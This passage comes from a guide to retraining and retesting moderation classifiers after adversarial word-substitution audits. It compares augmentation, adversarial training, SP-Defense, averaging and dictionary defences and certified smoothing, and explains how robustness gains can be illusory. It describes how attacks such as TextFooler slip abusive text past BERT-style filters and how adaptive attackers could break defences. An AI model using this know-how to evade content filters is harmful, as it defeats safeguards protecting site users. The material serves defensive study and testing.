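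The recommendation should be specific enough for someone to act on. For the invented site, it might be to release model A with a threshold of 0.80 and have staff read every review that scores between 0.60 and 0.80. The site would rerun the attack if it changed the model, the threshold or the band. It would reconsider the plan if more than 25,000 reviews a month fell in the band, because two moderators could no longer read them all.

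## Retraining on the examples found and testing again

After an audit, the site has altered texts with labels that people have checked. Adding these to the training data, the obvious repair, can fail completely. Hauser and colleagues used TextFooler to make 179,335 altered Yelp reviews and trained a new BERT classifier on these and the originals. TextFooler then succeeded on 95% of reviews, up from 90%. Other repairs work better. They range from a few hours of relabelling to thousands of extra classifier runs per text, so a site should start with those that need the least work and computing.

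### Correcting labels and filling gaps

The judges in an audit label some unaltered texts as well as the altered ones. If they often disagree with the site's labels on the unaltered texts, staff should first correct the labels of similar texts in the training data. If Larkspoon's moderators used to remove reviews that called a waiter an idiot but allowed reviews that used "fool", the filter has learned that distinction from them, and retraining on the same labels will teach it again.

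Many failures come from words that the classifier has rarely seen. Hauser and colleagues counted how often the words in successful attacks appeared in the training data. On AG News, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times, and their replacements 18 times. On Yelp, the medians were 4,240 and 19. The replacements also tended to be more typical of a wrong class. On AG News, 67% of the original words were relatively most common in the correct class, compared with 25% of the replacements.

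An auditor can make the same counts for the valid examples. If "fool" appears in only 3 of Larkspoon's 2,000 abusive training reviews, staff can search the archive for more reviews with similar insults. Real reviews are better than altered ones because they use the new words in natural contexts. But no archive contains enough examples of every insult, so the remaining repairs add artificial texts.

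### Augmentation and adversarial training

Augmentation makes altered copies of the training texts by a fixed recipe and gives them the original labels. The simplest recipe replaces a random word with another random word. Hauser and colleagues' recipe is closer to a real attack. It uses the classifier's gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most in each text, and replaces each with a word whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.5 in the counter-fitted embedding. Attacks tend to use the less similar candidates, so the recipe favours those too. It picks candidate $v_i$ for word $w$ with probability

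$$p(v_i) = \frac{1 - \cos(w, v_i)}{\sum_j \left(1 - \cos(w, v_j)\right)}.$$

If a word has two candidates with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, the recipe picks the less similar one 80% of the time. It takes little compute because it never checks whether the copy fools the classifier.

Adversarial training does check, because it runs an attack on the training texts. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, present A2T, a version designed to be affordable. The classifier first trains on ordinary texts for one epoch, which is one pass through the data. Before each of three further epochs, A2T attacks the current classifier until it has altered texts equal to 20% of the training set, skipping any text on which the attack fails. The classifier then trains on the original and altered texts together, to minimise

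$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y).$$

$L$ is the training loss for a text $x$ with label $y$, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, and $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the altered text. Yoo and Qi set $\alpha$ to 1, which gives both losses equal weight.

A2T's attack resembles TextFooler but ranks all the words with one gradient calculation instead of deleting them one by one. It also uses a smaller model to check sentence similarity. It took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 70%. The training also gave some protection against a variant that takes its replacements from a masked language model.

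Hauser and colleagues compared their augmentation with two kinds of adversarial training. In the table, each cell gives AG News first and Yelp second.

| Training | Hours | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3 / 0.5 | 94.57% / 97.31% | 84.99% / 90.47% |
| Augmentation | 5.6 / 9.1 | 94.82% / 97.10% | 52.37% / 29.79% |
| Adding TextFooler's examples once | 45.2 / 56.9 | 94.26% / 96.65% | 56.20% / 95.12% |
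| Making new adversarial examples throughout training | 160.3 / 107.9 | 92.83% / 95.94% | 34.54% / 59.52% |

Augmentation offers the best trade-off in this table between protection, training time and clean accuracy. Making new examples throughout training gave more protection on AG News, but it took 29 times as long and lowered clean accuracy by almost two percentage points. Its Yelp result is probably worse than it could have been, because Hauser and colleagues stopped that training early to save computing time.

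The researchers suspect that one round of retraining on the examples failed on Yelp because the reviews were too easy to attack, which left the new classifier less to learn from the altered versions. About 26% of the altered reviews differed from the original by only one or two words, compared with 11% of the altered AG News texts. A site whose filter is very easy to fool may therefore gain little from retraining on the examples from its first audit.

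*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolkit that runs the attacks and also includes modules for augmentation and adversarial training, so a site doesn't have to write its own software for these repairs.

### SP-Defense

Xu and colleagues' repair, SP-Defense, targets words that can each flip many decisions. For half of each training batch, it uses gradients to estimate which single-word replacement would most reduce the probability of the correct label, and makes that replacement. For the rest, it chooses at random among the original text, a copy with one random replacement, and a copy containing a word that is much more common in another class.

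Xu and colleagues then attacked the repaired classifiers with their single-word attack, SP-Attack. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT.

| Texts and classifier | No repair | Random augmentation | A2T | SP-Defense | Clean accuracy before / after SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 82.7% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 33.7% | 93.7% / 94.3% |
| Film-review sentences, BERT | 93.5% | 84.2% | 69.3% | 61.8% | 87.7% / 87.5% |
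| Sentiment sentences (SST2), BERT | 82.1% | 77.9% | 69.5% | 68.8% | 80.6% / 79.3% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 92.1% | 89.2% | 87.3% | 64.4% | 94.5% / 93.7% |
| AG News, DistilBERT | 89.9% | 69.5% | 64.8% | 43.1% | 94.0% / 94.3% |
| Film-review sentences, DistilBERT | 73.2% | 92.2% | 88.8% | 73.4% | 85.9% / 85.1% |
| Sentiment sentences (SST2), DistilBERT | 85.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 73.0% | 78.7% / 78.2% |
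| Hate speech, DistilBERT | 94.2% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 68.4% | 93.3% / 92.0% |

The AG News result for BERT is the best of the eight. On film reviews with DistilBERT, SP-Defense didn't help, and the other two repairs made the classifier considerably easier to attack. A site can't assume that a repair with good published results will work on its own model and texts. After SP-Defense, changing a single word could still flip between a third and three quarters of the correct decisions.

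MIT's news article misdescribes the AG News result. Chandler writes that attacks succeeded 66% of the time with competing methods of testing classifiers, and that the MIT system cut this to 33.7%. But the 66% is the success rate after random augmentation, which is a method of repairing classifiers, not testing them. The rate was 82.7% without any repair and 62.7% with A2T, a slightly stronger competing repair.

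SP-Attack is a favourable test for SP-Defense, because both rely on damaging single-word replacements. SP-Defense also lowered the success rates of TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, which can change several words, in 20 of 24 comparisons. The comparison with A2T isn't quite fair, because SP-Defense and random augmentation each had another 20,000 batches of 32 texts. That is about 75 passes through a training set of 8,500 film-review sentences, the size Yoo and Qi used, whereas A2T had three passes.

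SP-Defense also keeps the original label no matter which word it substitutes. If it changes "The jokes are always funny" to "The jokes are never funny", it trains the classifier to call the second sentence positive. Accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed, but ordinary test texts may contain too few such sentences to show the damage. A site that uses this repair should restrict substitutions to permitted synonyms, then test the retrained classifier on simple sentences with negations.

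### Defences that change the text before classifying it

Hauser and colleagues add another step to their augmented classifier. The system makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random near neighbours (ignoring stop words), and adds up the classifier's outputs. On AG News, this reduced TextFooler's success rate from 52.37% to 3.93%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 93.84%. Without augmentation, this step lowered clean accuracy to 87.89%, because the classifier hadn't been trained on such heavily altered texts.

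Hauser and colleagues obtained the 3.93% by running TextFooler against the classifier without the averaging step, then counting how many of the altered texts still fooled the system with averaging. It therefore doesn't measure how often an attack on the complete system would succeed. An attack normally stops as soon as the decision changes, so most of its texts are only just past the threshold, and almost any further change can reverse the decision. Hiding 5% of the words was enough to reverse up to 63% of successful attacks on AG News.

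An attacker who knew about the averaging could keep replacing words until the average score was well past the threshold. Hauser and colleagues expect this to be difficult, since random replacements make it harder to see which word matters, but they leave the test to future work. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic, stating in *Text-CRS* that adapted attacks can break defences that have no mathematical guarantee. Until someone runs the adapted attack, 3.93% should be treated as a lower limit. An auditor can run it by connecting the toolkit to the whole system. Each candidate may need several queries to average out the randomness, and at five each, 500 queries cover only 100 candidates.

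Random decisions cause another problem on a review site. If an abusive review has a 10% chance of getting through each time, someone who submits it five times has a 41% chance of success without changing a word. The site can prevent this by deriving the random seed from the text, so that the same review always gets the same decision.

In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) try to undo the attack instead. They ran a modified TextFooler on film reviews and built a dictionary of substitutions that often flip a sentiment classifier's prediction. Their defence treats every incoming review as if someone had attacked it. It reverses any substitution it finds in the dictionary, making several versions if more than one reversal is possible, and takes the majority vote of the classifier's predictions on these versions and the review as received. With BERT as the classifier,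 the defence cut TextFooler's success rate from 99% to under 10% and PWWS's from 97% to about 25%.

Enhos and colleagues acknowledge that the TextFooler result makes the defence look better than it is, because its dictionary came from the same source of synonyms that TextFooler uses. The defence caught only 22.1% of the substitutions. It restored the exact original word in 78.7% of those, or about 17% of all substitutions. An older method, FGWS, caught 68.9% and restored 42.0% of those, or about 29% of the total. Catching so few was often enough, presumably because the altered reviews were again only just past the threshold. The tests used texts altered to fool the undefended classifier, so they are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who avoids the words in the dictionary.

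The dictionary is also specific to one model. The most damaging substitutions for BERT differed from those for two other types of network, so a site would have to rebuild the dictionary after each retraining. Enhos and colleagues tested only positive and negative film reviews in English.

### Guarantees within a list of synonyms

A certified method guarantees that no combination of permitted substitutions will change the decision on a particular text. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) does this by replacing the classifier with a smoothed version, which makes many copies of a text, replaces each word with one drawn at random from a pool of related words, and returns the original classifier's most common decision across the copies.

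The guarantee works because a word and its synonym have nearly the same pool. Replacing one with the other therefore changes the random copies only slightly. For each word $i$, let $q_i$ be the smallest share of its pool that it has in common with any of its synonyms, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of copies that receive the correct label and the next most common one. If an attacker may change every word, the decision is safe whenever

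$$p_A - p_B > 2\left(1 - \prod_i q_i\right).$$

Suppose a review has ten replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.97. The product is 0.74, so the correct label needs a lead of about 0.53. A split of 80% to 20% gives a lead of 0.60, which is enough to certify the decision. If each overlap were 0.90, the required lead would be 1.30, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1.

On IMDB film reviews, an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 91% on unaltered text to 20.1% under TextFooler's attack. SAFER certified correct decisions on 87.35% of the reviews. Its certified accuracy depended heavily on the size of the pools. With a convolutional network, it was 65.58% with pools of up to 20 words, 81.16% with pools of 100, and 65.13% with pools of 1,000. Certified accuracy fell with the largest pools because the copies differed so much from the original that clean accuracy dropped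 to 67.54%.

Zhang and colleagues' Text-CRS also covers reordered, inserted and deleted words. For substitutions, it makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones. With BERT, its best certified accuracy was 92.8% on AG News, 93.6% on Amazon reviews and 89.6% on IMDB. SAFER's best results in the same tests were 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points lower.

Certified accuracy means very little unless the reader knows which changes it covers. Ye and colleagues report 24.92% for SAFER on Amazon reviews, while Zhang and colleagues report up to 90.2% for the same method. The studies used different classifiers, and Ye and colleagues required the decision to stay the same even if every word changed at once. In Zhang and colleagues' results, certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and drops to zero beyond a certain point.

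A guarantee also depends on the synonym list. As Ye and colleagues note, it doesn't apply if an abuser uses a word that isn't on the list. If the list wrongly treats "amateur" as a synonym for "idiot", a certified filter that rejects "Our waitress was an idiot" must also reject the fair criticism that she was an amateur.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues classified 100,000 random copies of each text. At that rate, a site with 1,000,000 reviews a month would need 100 billion classifier runs a month. It could certify a sample for the audit and use far fewer copies for live decisions, but some of those decisions would differ from the full calculation. For most review sites, certification is probably more useful for comparing candidate models than for daily moderation.

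### Improvements that aren't real

A retrained classifier can look much better than it is if it is retested on texts it was trained on. Xu and colleagues found that SP-Defense raised BERT's ρ on film reviews from 86.4% to 99.8% on training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test texts. A developer who adds the audit's altered reviews to the training data, then repeats the audit on the same reviews, will get a figure like the 99.8%. Holding back some altered versions doesn't help if other versions of the same reviews are in the training data.

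The classifier may also have learned to resist only one attack. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a film-review classifier on examples from DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. The table gives accuracy under four attacks for this classifier, the original, and two versions of the original that differ only in how they report their scores.

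| Classifier | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 31.4% |
| Trained on DeepWordBug's examples | 37.4% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| Original, with scores pushed towards 0 and 1 | 65.6% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 37.7% |
| Original, with scores pushed towards 0.5 | 32.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 31.2% |

Training on DeepWordBug's examples improved accuracy by 17 points against DeepWordBug but by only 3 to 6 points against the attacks that replace words.

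A stronger search can have the same effect as a different attack. Fazla and colleagues tested BeamAttack, which uses beam search, on an adversarially trained RoBERTa classifier, and the attack changed between 87% and 100% of the decisions in five misinformation tasks. An auditor who had used only BERT-ATTACK, which failed on most of the propaganda texts, would have thought the classifier fairly robust. But when human judges read a sample of BeamAttack's texts, they found that 7% kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample came from the fact-checking task, and almost all of its texts targeted the adversarially trained RoBERTa. The valid success rate may therefore have been low even though the attack nearly always changed the decision.

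The last two rows of the table above show a stranger effect. Pushing the scores towards 0 and 1 tripled accuracy under TextFooler, but the classifier would still make exactly the same decision on every text. Raina and colleagues changed only the temperature $T$ in the formula that turns the classifier's raw outputs $l_c$ into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

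Suppose the raw output for "positive" is 4 points above the one for "negative", and deleting a word reduces the lead to 3. With $T = 1$, the positive score falls from 0.982 to 0.953, and the attack can use this drop to identify the word as important. With $T = 0.1$, the positive scores before and after the deletion are so close to 1 that single precision rounds both to exactly 1. The scores then give the attack no guidance, though the altered texts that fool the classifier still exist.

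Raina and colleagues found that some methods of adversarial training unintentionally produce classifiers that are almost 100% confident in nearly every decision. One was 56.5% accurate under TextFooler, but most of the apparent gain disappeared once the attacker corrected the temperature. They recommend making this correction in every robustness test. They also found that training at a higher temperature can produce a real improvement in robustness.

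An auditor with grey-box access can avoid the problem by giving the search the raw outputs and judging success by the live system's decision. Changing the temperature in the live system would be a mistake unless the site also adjusts its threshold, because the change can move a review across 0.80 even though the highest-scoring class stays the same.

A repair can also seem to work because the classifier flags fewer texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, switched off one of the 144 attention heads (small components that relate words to each other) in a RoBERTa toxicity classifier. Its accuracy on 2,415 altered comments that had fooled it rose by 70.4 percentage points. But only 583 of the 7,400 comments the attack started from were toxic, so at least 1,832 of the 2,415, or 76%, were acceptable comments that the attack had caused the classifier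 to flag. A classifier that never flagged anything would get all of those right and do better than the repaired one. On unaltered comments, half of them toxic, switching off the head reduced accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%.

### The retest

The retest needs some preparation before retraining starts. The following steps assume that the site still has the old classifier and can attack both.

1. Before retraining, divide the audit's original texts into a repair set and a test set, and keep every version of a text in the same set. The developers get only the repair set. Add fresh texts that arrived after the audit, with labels confirmed by staff.
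2. Set the new threshold. Retraining shifts the scores, so 0.80 may no longer mean what it did. Choose the threshold at which the new classifier wrongly removes the same share of acceptable texts as the old one, using texts outside the test set. Otherwise a filter that simply rejects more can pass for a more robust one.
3. Rerun all the original attacks against the complete new system, including any averaging or dictionary, with the same settings and budgets as before. Use the raw outputs to guide the search if they are available.
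4. Add at least one attack that played no part in the retraining, as Yoo and Qi advise, with a different source of words. If the developers trained on embedding neighbours, use candidates from a language model.
5. Have people judge the altered texts from both classifiers without knowing which is which, and compare the valid success rates on the texts that both classifiers got right before the attack.
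6. Run the old valid examples as a regression set, which checks that known errors haven't returned.
7. Compare clean accuracy and each kind of error by class, language and the groups that texts mention.

Errors on the regression set are a reason to reject a repair, but a good result is only weak evidence that the repair worked. The tests of transferred attacks showed that altered texts often fail to fool a different classifier, even one that nobody has hardened. Yoo and Qi report that classifiers trained with A2T correctly labelled over 70% of the film and Yelp reviews that had fooled the ordinary BERT, but a different classifier without that training might also have labelled many of them correctly.

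A repair can help some groups more than others. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off two heads in a BERT classifier, its accuracy on altered comments rose by 90.0 points for comments about Hindus but by 49.7 points for comments about Black people. Some groups may have had few comments, and part of the difference may come from how many comments in each group were toxic. The site should therefore compare missed abuse and wrong removals separately for each group, with uncertainty intervals.

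If the new classifier fails the retest, the developers can try another repair, but each attempt makes the test set less useful. If they see which texts failed, they will tend to choose repairs that suit those texts. The auditor should give them only the overall result, or draw new texts for the next round.

The site should also decide in advance what will trigger the next audit. A new model, a vendor's update, a new language and a new kind of text all justify one, and so does a published attack clearly stronger than those already used. If people resubmit similar versions of rejected posts more often, or readers report more posts that the filter let through, people may have found a weakness. Even if nothing seems to have changed, a yearly audit with recent texts is sensible.

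Some changes need only a partial retest. If Larkspoon lowered its threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 without changing the classifier, the auditor would only have to rerun the attacks with the new target and recount the wrongly removed reviews.
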